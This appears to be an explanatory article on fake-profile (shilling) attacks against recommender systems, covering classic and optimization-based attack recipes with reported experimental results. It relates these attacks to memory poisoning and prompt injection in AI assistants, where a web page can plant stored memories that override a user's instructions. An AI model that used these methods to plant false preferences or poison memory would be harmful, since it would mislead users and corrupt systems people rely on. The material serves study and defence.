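# What fake-profile attacks on recommender systems teach about personalized AI assistants

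## What do recommenders and personalized assistants learn from, and who can write to it?

A recommender system suggests products, films, songs or other items to a person based on what that person and others have liked before. Online shops and streaming services rely on these systems, and because recommendations can sell things, people have tried to manipulate them since at least the early 2000s. In one kind of attack, called shilling or profile injection, someone opens fake accounts and enters false ratings so that the system recommends a chosen item to other people more or less often. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now also build up a record of what each user wants and adapt their answers to it, so an outsider who can alter that record may be able to steer the answers. How far the research on recommender systems applies to assistants depends on what each kind of system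 learns from and who can write to it.

### The rating matrix

Recommender research usually starts from a rating matrix, a table with one row for each user and one column for each item. Each entry records how much the user liked the item. An account's profile is its row of ratings, clicks or purchases.

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes two sources for the entries, explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is an opinion that a user gives on purpose, such as a star rating for a film on Netflix or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a TiVo video recorder. Implicit feedback is behavior from which the system infers an opinion, such as purchases, browsing, searches or mouse movements. It is easier to collect but harder to interpret. If a visitor spends more time on page B than on page A, the visitor probably prefers B, but the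 log doesn't show that the visitor disliked A.

Almost the whole table is blank, since nobody has rated more than a small fraction of a large catalog. *Recommender Systems for Online and Mobile Social Networks* (2023), a survey, cites more than 99% empty entries for commercial systems. A blank may mean that the user doesn't know the item, or that they know it but didn't care to give an opinion. Collaborative filtering uses the recorded preferences of many people to try to estimate the missing entries, and so predict what one person will like.

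### Three ways to fill in a blank

The user-user neighbor method finds people whose past ratings resemble the user's and predicts the user's rating of an item from theirs, for instance by taking a weighted average. The table below shows part of a small example from *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005), in which the system has to predict Alice's rating of Item 6. Ratings run from 0 (dislike) to 1 (like). The last column gives each profile's correlation with Alice's, where 1 is a perfect match.

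| Profile | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Match with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | ? | |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Attack 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Attack 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 1.0 | 0.97 |

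Among the honest users, User 3 is closest to Alice and gave Item 6 the lowest possible rating, so the system would not recommend it. Then Eve, whose book is Item 6, adds profiles that imitate real ones but give her book the highest rating. One of them matches Alice exactly, so it becomes her nearest neighbor and changes the prediction from 0.0 to 1.0. Using three neighbors instead of one does not protect Alice, because two of the three are now Eve's profiles. The example favors Eve by assuming she can copy real profiles precisely, which Burke and colleagues doubt anyone could do in practice.

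The item-item neighbor method compares columns instead of rows. To predict a person's rating of *Saving Private Ryan*, it finds films that tend to get similar ratings from the same people (perhaps other war films or Tom Hanks films) and checks how this person rated them. Eve's profiles would fail against this method. Although she controls every entry in her own rows, she can only add to columns that real users have already partly filled, and the entries she chose don't make Item 6's ratings any more similar to those of the books Alice enjoys.

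Matrix factorization does without neighbors. It describes every user and every item with a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them, which it learns from the known ratings. In a simplified illustration by Koren and colleagues there are only two: how serious or escapist a film is, and whether it appeals more to men or to women. Each viewer has a matching pair of numbers for how much he or she likes such films. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the film's numbers by the viewer's and adds up the products:

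$\hat r_{ui} = q_i \cdot p_u$

Here $q_i$ is the list for item $i$ and $p_u$ the list for user $u$. Fuller versions add a baseline to account for generous raters and well-liked films. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer called Joe gives 0.3 less than average, the baseline for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9 stars, before accounting for Joe's particular tastes.

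To learn the lists, the system looks for the numbers that make its predictions miss the known ratings by the least, which means minimizing

$\sum (r_{ui} - q_i \cdot p_u)^2 + \lambda(\lVert q_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_u\rVert^2)$

over all known ratings $r_{ui}$. The part after $\lambda$ penalizes large values, so that the model does not fit accidents in the data too closely. A false rating enters this sum as one more term, on the same footing as an honest one. It can therefore shift an item's numbers, and with them the predictions for people who have nothing in common with the fake account.

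### How an assistant personalizes itself

An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes a reply to whatever text it receives. That text, called the model's context, contains the user's request and anything else the company's software adds. Most personalization comes from these additions, which differ from user to user while the model stays the same. The software draws them from assistant memory, a stock of facts, preferences and past episodes.

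Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of a memory into six phases. If a user mentions in passing that they are vegetarian, the software extracts this from the conversation and saves it in the write phase. In the store phase, it indexes the entry and may compress it or merge it with others. When the user asks for dinner ideas months later, the software searches for related entries in the retrieve phase, by keyword or by a numerical measure of closeness in meaning, and adds what it finds to the model's context. In the execute phase, the model uses the saved entry to suggest meatless recipes. The other two phases cover sharing memories between agents or users, and deleting or repairing them.

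The write phase has changed quickly. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, ChatGPT usually needed a strong cue to save something, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and writes memories without being asked, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system around that process, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Claude saves memories as separate topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It can also search old chats, and it keeps a separate memory for each project.

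Assistants no longer learn only from conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. Google's Gemini can draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search if the user turns the connection on. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google executive Josh Woodward (2026) explains that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to conclude that a user loves golf, when the user actually loves a son who plays it. If incidental evidence can produce a false preference by accident, somebody could probably supply such evidence on purpose, for example through an inbox, which consists largely of text that other people wrote.

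### Three places where false preferences can enter

Recommenders and personalized assistants can pick up false preferences from pooled user data, an individual user's history, or item descriptions. These sources differ in who can write to them and who is harmed by false data.

Anyone who can open an account can write to a recommender's pooled data, and everyone whose predictions draw on that data is exposed. Eve took this route and needed no one else's password. The operator can't forbid strangers to change the system's behavior, because a recommender is meant to learn from them, but it can make fake accounts more expensive. Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, consider asking each user for a credit card number or learning only from purchases. They expect the card check to drive people away from services such as YouTube, where nobody is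 buying anything. They also note that a system limited to purchases gives up page views, which are far more numerous and can improve recommendations.

As OpenAI and Anthropic describe it, memory for individual accounts uses what it saves from one person's chats to serve that person, rather than pooling it across users. But some organizations run a shared memory that serves several users, and OpenAI may train its models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts whose owners leave the relevant setting on.

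**One person's own history.** An account's history is meant to record only its owner's activity, but other people can write to it too. If it is false, only the owner gets worse recommendations. A recommender logs what an account or a browser did, whether or not the owner meant to do it, so an outsider who can trigger activity in someone else's browser can plant false interests in that person's history. This is called history pollution. An assistant logs text, which can come from any source it encounters. Lin and colleagues list explicit instructions, automatic summaries, observations of the outside world and memories received from other agents as sources of an assistant's memories. In one attack they survey, the attacker only has to alter a web page that the assistant visits during ordinary work. Researchers call it memory poisoning when someone causes an assistant to store false or biased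 entries.

Sellers and publishers write the text that describes their own items, such as product descriptions and web pages, so the attacker here is often the text's rightful owner. The attack affects any user whose request brings up the item. False descriptions directly mislead recommenders that match the features of items to a user's tastes instead of comparing users with one another. Burke and colleagues compare this to search engine spam, in which web authors stuff their pages with misleading keywords. They point to Google's ranking as a partial remedy. It combined the words on a page with a measure of authority drawn from the wider web, so misleading keywords helped a page less than they would in a search engine that looked only at content.

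A product page can contain text addressed to the assistant reading it. If the assistant follows that text as an instruction, the attack is called a prompt injection. Its effect normally ends with the session. But if the assistant saves something from the page, the seller's text becomes part of the user's own history and can reappear in any later conversation.

### Push, nuke and the first incidents

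*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) uses the now-standard terms for two kinds of attack on recommenders. A push attack tries to make the system recommend an item to more users, and a nuke attack tries to make it recommend an item to fewer. Lam and Riedl also mention a cruder aim, which is to spoil all of a service's recommendations so that people stop using it and a competitor benefits. The terms "push" and "nuke" fit assistants fairly well too. An attacker could push an airline by planting a memory that the user prefers it, or nuke it by planting a memory that the user had a dreadful flight with it.

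Early papers cited a handful of incidents to show that the threat was real, but not all were equally relevant. Lam and Riedl mention Sony Pictures, which admitted in June 2001 that it had promoted films with invented quotations from critics. Sony attributed the praise to a single made-up reviewer, David Manning, supposedly of the *Ridgefield Press*, a small weekly in Connecticut. Sony later had to pay $1.5 million to settle a class-action lawsuit, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Phony critics*. The case was ordinary deception, because Sony used the quotations as publicity for human readers and no recommender system took them in.

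In December 2002, visitors to Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the Christian broadcaster Pat Robertson, saw a sex manual for gay men listed under "Customers who shopped for this item also shopped for these items". Amazon's software generated that list automatically from what visitors viewed and bought, according to Neowin's summary of a CNET report (*Amazon gets naughty!*). Amazon removed the link and investigated. Its spokeswoman said that the pairing did not come from hundreds of customers visiting both items, and Christianity Today concluded that someone had tampered with the recommendations (*Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out*, 2002).

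That is probably right, though the statement doesn't specify how many people or visits it took. The pranksters then moved to a part of the page where customers post suggestions by hand. Posts there fool readers without manipulating an algorithm, so the episode included both kinds of attack. Yan and Van Roy add that the motive may not have been commercial.

Lam and Riedl's remaining example is eBay, where some members bought good feedback from others to improve their reputations. Those false ratings did enter a pooled record, but eBay used it to track reputations, and nobody needed to imitate another user's tastes. Few attacks on collaborative filtering had therefore been publicly documented when the research began. Most of what researchers know about shilling comes from experiments in which they add fake profiles to real rating data and measure the effect.

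### A number in an average, a sentence in the context

The effect of a single false entry depends heavily on what kind of entry it is. A rating is a number on a fixed scale, and the system combines it with other numbers. If 100 people have given a film 3 stars on average, one false 5-star rating raises the average to about 3.02. The attacker cannot enter a number above the scale's maximum or attach an argument. To shift the result further, the attacker needs more accounts or better-placed ones. Eve succeeded with few profiles because neighbor methods average the ratings of only a few people, and she had placed her copies among them.

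A stored memory is text, and the software does not average it with the user's other memories after retrieving it. The model reads it alongside the request, and it can contain a brand name, a reason or an instruction. In a study reviewed by Lin and colleagues, Xu and colleagues examined what happens when a retrieved memory conflicts with the user's current request. A sufficiently prominent memory could override the user's explicit instruction and determine which tools the assistant used, in what order and with what inputs. One memory may therefore have an effect that a shiller would need many fake profiles to achieve. In tests by Mao and colleagues, which the same survey describes, saved notes sometimes expressed a user's claim with more confidence than the user had, and editing those notes made the assistants rely on the claim less.

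Text does give the defender an advantage, because people can read it. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) contrasts the profiles inside conventional platforms, which usually consist of learned numbers that users can neither interpret nor edit, with assistant profiles that users can inspect and correct in plain language. How much users can see varies by product. Anthropic states that everything Claude remembers appears in a list of topics in the settings. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details, and that the sources shown under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. In both products, a saved memory can outlast the conversation that produced it, so the false preference may remain even after the user deletes the offending chat.

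## How do a few fake profiles change what everyone else is recommended?

Eve's attack on Alice worked because Eve could copy Alice's ratings exactly. A real attacker rarely sees anyone's ratings, so they have to guess at profiles that resemble those of many strangers closely enough to affect the strangers' recommendations. Much of the early research on shilling was about how accurate these guesses need to be.

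In pioneering experiments in the early 2000s, Michael O'Mahony and colleagues first simulated an attacker with access to real users' profiles. They copied a sample of these profiles, added a top rating for the item they wanted to promote, and inserted the copies as new users. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, accept this as proof that collaborative filtering is unstable, but call it the least practical attack because the attacker must know so much. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, then found that attacks could still succeed when the attacker knew little about the items and their ratings.

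### The parts of a fake profile

*Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits* (Sundar, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides a fake profile into four parts. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote or demote, and it normally gets the highest or lowest possible rating. The attacker chooses selected items to make the profile resemble those of the users they want to reach. Filler items, usually chosen at random, make the profile look like a real user's. The attacker leaves all other items unrated.

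The classic attacks differ in how they fill the second and third parts:

| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Ratings scattered around the average of all ratings on the site | The overall average |
| Average | None | Ratings scattered around each item's own average | The average for every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few bestsellers, with top ratings | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
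| Segment | Items that a chosen group likes, with top ratings | Lowest ratings | What that group likes |
| Love/hate (a nuke attack) | None | Top ratings | Nothing about the ratings |

The average attack needs the most data, but a site may publish that data. MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a research group at the University of Minnesota, showed visitors each film's average rating, and the Internet Movie Database publishes similar figures. The bandwagon attack doesn't need the site's data. A few bestsellers receive a large share of all ratings, so a fake profile that praises *The Da Vinci Code* will overlap with those of many real readers. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that the bandwagon attack works nearly as well as the average attack against user-user systems.

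All five are simple recipes that someone could follow by hand. Later attackers had computers search for the most damaging ratings instead.

### The arithmetic of a push attack

The user-user method predicts how user $u$ will rate item $i$ with this formula:

$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_v w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_v |w_{u,v}|}$$

It starts from the user's average rating, $\bar r_u$. For each neighbor $v$, it calculates how far that neighbor's rating of the item, $r_{v,i}$, lies above or below the neighbor's average, $\bar r_v$. This corrects for people who rate everything generously. It then adds the average of these deviations to $\bar r_u$, giving more weight to neighbors with a higher similarity $w_{u,v}$ to the user.

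Suppose a user's average is 3.5 stars and the system finds three neighbors who have rated a certain film. Each has a similarity of 0.5. Two of them rated the film exactly at their own average, and the third rated it one star below. The prediction is

$$3.5 + \frac{0.5(0) + 0.5(-1) + 0.5(0)}{1.5} = 3.17$$

Now an attacker adds two fake users with a similarity of 0.6. Their ratings average 3.5 and they give the film 5 stars, a deviation of +1.5. The prediction becomes

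$$3.5 + \frac{-0.5 + 0.6(1.5) + 0.6(1.5)}{1.5 + 1.2} = 3.98$$

The film's predicted rating has gone from below the user's average to almost half a star above it, even though all three honest neighbors are still included. If the system used only the three closest neighbors, the fakes would also displace two of the honest ones. The prediction would then be at least 4.26, even if the remaining honest neighbor was the one who disliked the film.

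The formula also helps explain why the love/hate attack works. A profile that gives 5 stars to 50 filler items and 1 star to the target has an average of 4.92, so its rating of the target counts as a deviation of −3.92. If the profile's average were 3.5, the same rating would count as only −2.5. Sundar and colleagues describe the attack as surprisingly effective for something so simple, but say the reverse version, which pushes an item by giving the filler items low ratings, works less well. The deviation would be just as large in the reverse version, so its size can't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that the average film in these data sets has about 3.6 stars, so its rating has more room to fall than to rise.

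### An experiment on a million film ratings

Lam and Riedl tested the random and average attacks on MovieLens data containing 999,799 ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They chose 22 target films, ranging from one with no ratings to one with 2,654. They then added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, who all gave the targets 5 stars in a push attack or 1 star in a nuke attack. They ran 24 experiments, one for each combination of attack type, aim (push or nuke), number of fake users and recommendation algorithm (user-user or item-item).

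Lam and Riedl had each fake user rate every film, because practical neighbor methods discount a similarity based on only a few shared ratings. In their user-user system, two people with only 10 rated films in common would keep a fifth of their similarity. Rating everything avoids the discount, but it also makes the attack larger than the number of accounts suggests. The average real user had rated 134 films. The 100 fake users made up 1.3% of all accounts but contributed about 340,000 ratings, a quarter of the total after the attack.

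Lam and Riedl measured the effect with several metrics. Prediction shift is the average change in the targets' predicted ratings, and here a positive number means a change in the direction the attacker wanted. Top-40 appearances count how many of the 22 targets are among the 40 films the system ranks highest for a user. Films that tie for the last places on the list each count as a fraction. Mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings across all films, measured on real ratings the researchers had held back from the system.

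These are the results with 100 fake users:

| Attack | Algorithm | Prediction shift | Change in top-40 appearances | Change in mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, push | User-user | 1.300 | +1,918% | +0.019 |
| Average, push | Item-item | 0.471 | +117% | +0.010 |
| Random, push | User-user | 0.830 | +1,649% | +0.009 |
| Random, push | Item-item | 0.069 | +229% | +0.004 |
| Average, nuke | User-user | 0.956 | −75% | +0.023 |
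| Average, nuke | Item-item | 0.361 | −71% | +0.014 |
| Random, nuke | User-user | 0.759 | −32% | +0.010 |
| Random, nuke | Item-item | −0.092 | +333% | +0.004 |

Before the attack, the user-user system put an average of 0.57 target films in each user's top 40. A 1,918% increase brings this to about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list. The item-item system started at an average of 0.24, and a 117% increase brings it to only about 0.5, so most users would still see none of the target films.

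The choice of algorithm mattered more than the size or quality of the attack. Adding 25 random profiles shifted user-user predictions by 0.499, slightly more than the shift in item-item predictions from adding 100 average profiles. A colleague who reviewed the paper suspected that the user-user system was vulnerable because it used only 20 neighbors, so fake profiles could easily displace honest ones. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbors. The results barely changed, and the larger neighborhood was slightly easier to attack overall.

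Adding fake users brought the attacker diminishing returns. Quadrupling the number of average profiles from 25 to 100 raised the user-user prediction shift by only about a quarter, from 1.032 to 1.300.

### When a shifted prediction doesn't reach the list

Most online shops show customers a short list of suggestions instead of a predicted rating for every product. Lam and Riedl examined 137,991 MovieLens searches to see how far people read down such lists, and found that half ended within the first 40 films. An attack that lifts a film from 500th place to 200th would therefore achieve very little. Measuring an attack by prediction shift misses this because a rise from 2 stars to 3 counts the same as a rise from 4 to 5, although only the second is likely to put a film on anyone's list.

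The two kinds of measurement sometimes moved in opposite directions. As the number of average profiles pushing films in the item-item system grew from 25 to 100, the prediction shift rose from 0.363 to 0.471, but the gain in top-40 appearances fell from 158% to 117%. Random profiles hardly changed item-item predictions, yet they more than tripled the targets' appearances. Random profiles meant to nuke the targets in the item-item system instead made them appear over four times as often. Lam and Riedl weren't sure why this attack backfired. They had seen in small examples that pushing an item for some users can nuke it for others, which may be part of the explanation.

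Another metric that O'Mahony and colleagues had used, power of attack, is the share of predictions that the attacker fails to force to the end of the scale. With 100 average profiles pushing the targets, it was 0.519 for the user-user system, so about 48% of predictions for the targets reached 5 stars. For the item-item system it was 0.999. But Lam and Riedl warn against relying on this number alone. The item-item method rarely predicts extreme ratings for any film, so a high score doesn't prove that an attack had no effect. Later researchers often report the hit ratio instead, which is the share of users whose recommendation list contains the target.

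### Why overall accuracy hardly moves

No attack raised the mean absolute error by more than 0.023 stars. MovieLens displayed its predictions in steps of half a star, so users probably would not have noticed the increase.

The change is small mostly because the 22 targets had received about 10,000 of the million real ratings. Even if an attack added 1.3 stars of error to each of those, the average error across all ratings would rise by only 0.013. The average push attack on the user-user system raised it by 0.019, so the fake ratings of other films probably added a little error too. An attack on a single target would raise the average error even less.

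An operator who watches overall accuracy might still notice some attacks. Lam and Riedl had expected attacks to go undetected this way, but decided that their evidence neither supported nor refuted this, because some of the changes in accuracy were as large as the improvements researchers consider significant when comparing algorithms. They advise operators to watch such numbers "but worry anyway". Their own fake users would have been easy to catch by other means, since nobody else had rated all 3,404 films.

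There is also some evidence that false predictions can be partly self-fulfilling. In an earlier study by Cosley and colleagues, people who saw a manipulated prediction tended to rate the film closer to it. It is unclear whether they had changed their minds or were just going along with the system. Either way, honest users' ratings would pass some of the attacker's bias on to others and make the false prediction look more accurate than it was.

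In the user-user system, films with few ratings gained the most top-40 appearances from a push attack, and the number of ratings explained 87% of the variation between films. Judging by the formula, this is because only people who have rated a film can serve as neighbors when the system predicts a rating for it. If seven real users have rated a film, 100 fake ones easily outnumber them. This is a problem for shops because new products start with few ratings and are also the ones that sellers most want to promote. Lam and Riedl suggest starting them off with ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers. One long-time MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films there, but the researchers looked for signs of it and found none.

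### How attackers reached item-item systems

To reach Alice in an item-item system, Eve has to change which items the system considers similar to her book. The systems in these experiments measured the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ like this:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\sum_u (r_{u,i} - \bar r_u)(r_{u,j} - \bar r_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_u (r_{u,i} - \bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_u (r_{u,j} - \bar r_u)^2}}$$

Each user who rated both items adds one product to the top of the fraction. The product is large and positive if the user rated both far above their own average, or both far below it. Dividing by the bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1.

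Suppose an average attack uses a fake profile to push a new horror film. The profile's ratings average about 3.6, so its 5 stars for the target are a deviation of +1.4. If it gives *Psycho* that film's usual rating of, say, 4 stars, that is a deviation of only +0.4. The product of the two deviations is 0.56, which does little to make the films look similar. The attacker chose these ratings to make the profile look like a typical user's, and typical ratings don't link the target to any particular film.

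Burke and colleagues saw that an attacker could instead design the ratings to create such a tie. In their new version of the Alice example, five fake profiles give top ratings to Eve's book and the items Alice liked, and varied or lower ratings to the other items. This raised the similarity between Eve's book and Alice's favorite, Item 1, from −0.78 to 0.77. But the attacker needs to know what Alice likes, and has to build a new set of profiles for the next victim.

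The segment attack aims at a group instead. If Eve has written a fantasy novel for children, she can guess that her best customers like Harry Potter, even though she may not know any individual reader's favorites. Mobasher and colleagues found that the attack worked best when the profile gave 5 stars to the group's favorites and the target, and 1 star to the filler items. Suppose a profile rates three horror classics and the target at 5 and 36 other films at 1. Its average rating is 1.4, so the target and each of the classics have a deviation of +3.6. The product of the target's deviation and a classic's is now about 13, more than twenty times as much as in the average attack. The profile also makes the target look slightly less similar to the 36 fillers.

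To test this, Mobasher and colleagues used a smaller MovieLens data set with 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings. They targeted horror fans, defined as users who had given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of five films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. They pushed 50 films, one at a time, and compared the effect on these fans with the effect on users in general. Predicted ratings for the fans shifted much more, and the pushed films appeared in their recommendations far more often. A segment of Harrison Ford fans gave similar results. The effect was strongest for people who liked three of the chosen films, but still strong for those who liked two.

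Williams and colleagues report a shift of 0.6 stars for horror fans in an item-item system when fake profiles equaled 1% of the real users, or about ten accounts in this data set. Moving an average film to the top of the scale would take a shift of 1.4. But an author or studio doesn't need to reach everyone, and ten accounts are few to create for a noticeable advantage among likely buyers. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) also consider such attacks realistic in *Segment-based injection attacks against collaborative filtering recommender systems*. So item-item systems resist attacks that imitate typical users, but they are much more vulnerable to an attacker who understands how they work.

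The segment attack can bring Eve's book to the attention of fantasy readers, but it isn't designed to put the book ahead of Harry Potter. Burke and colleagues first imagined an attack that would push Eve's book and nuke its rivals at the same time. But in a user-user system, profiles that rated the rivals low would no longer resemble fans of the genre, who presumably like some of those rivals. The version that Mobasher and colleagues tested instead gives the best-known rivals top ratings.

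### What an attack costs

In *Attacking Recommender Systems*, Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007) weigh what an attacker gains from shilling against the financial cost of entering the ratings. An attack becomes unattractive when it costs more than the extra sales bring in, even if it is still possible.

The most visible things an attacker needs are accounts and ratings. A program can enter ratings easily, but a site can require each new user to pass a test that is hard for programs, or limit how quickly a profile can grow. Mobasher and colleagues therefore expect attackers to prefer a small number of short profiles. The difficulty of an attack also depends on what a site requires for each rating. If a shop accepted ratings only from buyers, the 100 fake users in the MovieLens experiment would have had to make about 340,000 purchases.

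Short profiles aren't always weaker. According to Williams and colleagues, the average attack can succeed with few filler items, although the random attack usually needs to rate everything. But when Sundar and colleagues used a random attack to push an unpopular film, which averaged 1.9 stars, adding more fake profiles brought it to more people, while making each profile longer could reduce the film's reach. The best length evidently depends on details of the system that an outsider would have to find out, such as how much it discounts small overlaps.

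Knowledge is the other main requirement for an attack. Sundar and colleagues think that attacks requiring detailed data would probably need help from an insider, which they consider very unlikely. They see a moderately effective attack that uses public information as the greater threat. Attackers can also get missing information from the system itself. In a probe attack, they honestly rate a few items, then use the system's recommendations and predicted ratings to fill out their fake profiles. Burke and colleagues argue that a site shouldn't depend on keeping its algorithm secret, but every round of probing still takes the attacker some effort.

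Finally, users or the operator may notice the attack. A classical music enthusiast who is recommended a heavy metal album may become suspicious, which gives attackers another reason to aim at people who might want the product. To look less conspicuous to the operator, a fake user can give the target 4 stars instead of 5. In the worked example above, this would reduce the two fake users' deviation from +1.5 to +0.5, and the prediction would rise from 3.17 to only 3.54 instead of 3.98. That is less than half the original effect, and even 100 such profiles wouldn't raise the prediction to 3.98.

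## What changed when attackers began to compute their fake profiles?

An attacker can have a computer work out which fake ratings would help the target item most, instead of following a fixed recipe. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) formulates this as an optimization problem for matrix factorization. Many later attacks are attempts to solve some version of that problem with less knowledge of the system.

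### A problem inside a problem

Suppose an attacker can add a fixed number of fake users, each of whom may rate only so many items. Let $X$ stand for the real ratings, $F$ for the fake ones, and $\theta$ for everything the recommender learns from them, such as the lists of numbers in matrix factorization. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_F\; R(\theta^*(F)) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(F)=\arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta; X, F)$$

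The part after "where" is the operator's ordinary training, which looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes the error $L$ on all the ratings, real and fake. The attacker chooses $F$ to maximize the payoff $R$ from the trained system. In a push attack, $R$ can be the sum of the target's predicted ratings over all real users. Li and colleagues also define a payoff that penalizes any change to other predictions. Lam and Riedl had found that an attack hardly changes overall accuracy, and an attacker can use this payoff to aim for that result.

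The problem is hard because fake ratings affect the attacker's payoff only through training. In principle, the attacker has to retrain the recommender to see the effect of changing one rating. Trying every possibility is infeasible, because a single profile with 90 ratings on a five-star scale can take $5^{90}$ forms, or about $10^{63}$, even after the attacker has chosen the 90 items.

It would help to know the slope for each fake rating, meaning how much the payoff would change if that rating went up slightly. Li and colleagues get this from a condition that holds once training has finished. At that point, no small change to an item's numbers can reduce the error any further. If the users' lists $p_u$ stay fixed, item $i$'s list must be

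$$q_i=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_u p_u p_u^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\sum_u r_{ui}\,p_u$$

where the sums cover everyone who rated the item, including fake users. Training has now become a formula, and the slope follows from it.

To illustrate the formula, suppose each user and item has one number, $\lambda$ is 1, and ratings are measured as deviations from the average. Nine real users, each with the number 1, give a film an average rating, so the film's number is 0. A fake user whose number is also 1 then rates it 1.4 stars above average. The film's number becomes $1.4/(1+10)$, and each real user's predicted rating rises by 0.13 stars. If the fake user's number were 3, the rise would be $4.2/(1+18)$, or 0.22 stars. With the fake user's number still at 3 but 99 real users instead of nine, the rise would be 0.04 stars.

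In the random and average attacks, filler items mostly made a profile look ordinary. Here they also determine how much the profile's rating of the target counts, because the recommender learns the fake user's number from the filler ratings.

The computer starts with random fake ratings, trains the recommender, adjusts each fake rating in the direction that strengthens the attack, and repeats. Li and colleagues tested this on MovieLens data with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. Computed ratings moved the target's predictions further than random ones did. However, the method optimized the ratings but chose the films at random, unlike real people, so a simple statistical test could identify the fake users. A version that imitated real rating habits was slightly less effective.

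The attacker in these tests knew all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings. Li and colleagues defend this as a way to test the worst case.

### Estimating the effect without the real system

An outsider usually can't train a company's recommender, so later attacks approximate the inner problem. In one approach, the attacker trains a substitute recommender on copied ratings plus the fake ones, improves the fake profiles against it, and hopes that they also work on the real system. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack of this kind called Leg-UP. Tracking how a fake rating affects every step of the substitute's training would take too much time and memory, so Leg-UP calculates the slope from the last step alone.

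Influence estimates avoid retraining altogether. They come from statistics, and Huang (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, uses this version:

$$I(z,t) = -\nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is one training example and $t$ is the prediction the attacker cares about. The last factor measures how strongly the example pushes the model's parameters to change. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the training data as a whole resist that change, and the first factor measures how much the prediction responds to it. The estimate is exact only for tiny changes, so it becomes less reliable as an attack grows. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) used such estimates to find the most influential users for a given target item, and its attacks outperformed earlier ones on matrix factorization.

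An attacking program that uses reinforcement learning needs no model of the recommender. It learns by trial and error, entering some fake activity, checking what the system recommends, and adjusting. Lin, Chen and colleagues consider this impractical against most recommenders because it requires regular feedback from the system.

### From generated profiles to a single fake user

O'Mahony's first simulated attackers copied real users' profiles. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020) returned to this idea in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* with an attack called AUSH. It keeps some of a real user's ratings as filler and uses a neural network to add ratings for a few selected items. A second network is trained to distinguish the resulting profiles from real ones, and the first is trained to produce profiles that the second classifies as real. Such a pair is called a generative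 adversarial network.

AUSH added 50 fake users to each of three data sets, which had 780 to 2,928 real users. Its advantage over older attacks was uneven. In one matrix factorization system trained on MovieLens data, it put randomly chosen targets into the top ten of 18.5% of users, compared with 17.9% for the average attack. For films with hardly any ratings, the random attack did slightly better than AUSH, with 52.8% against 50.6%. On Amazon's car products, the segment attack reached 11.3% of users and AUSH only 5.4%. AUSH clearly beat the average attack in a neural version of matrix factorization, with 17.0% against 11.1% on MovieLens. Its designers also wanted profiles that are harder to detect, which the next section covers.

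Leg-UP, its 2022 successor, directly optimizes the target's exposure on the substitute model. Lin and colleagues tested it with 50 fake users on seven data sets and six recommenders. It reached the most users in 30 of the 42 combinations. The hand-made segment attack reached the most in eight and came first or second in 28.

The profiles transferred much better to some systems than to others. On MovieLens, Leg-UP put its targets into the top-ten recommendations of 86% of users in one matrix factorization system, 25% in another and 1.5% in a neural network that compares items. The substitute was also a form of matrix factorization, so a substitute can be a poor predictor of an attack's success even when it is similar to the real system.

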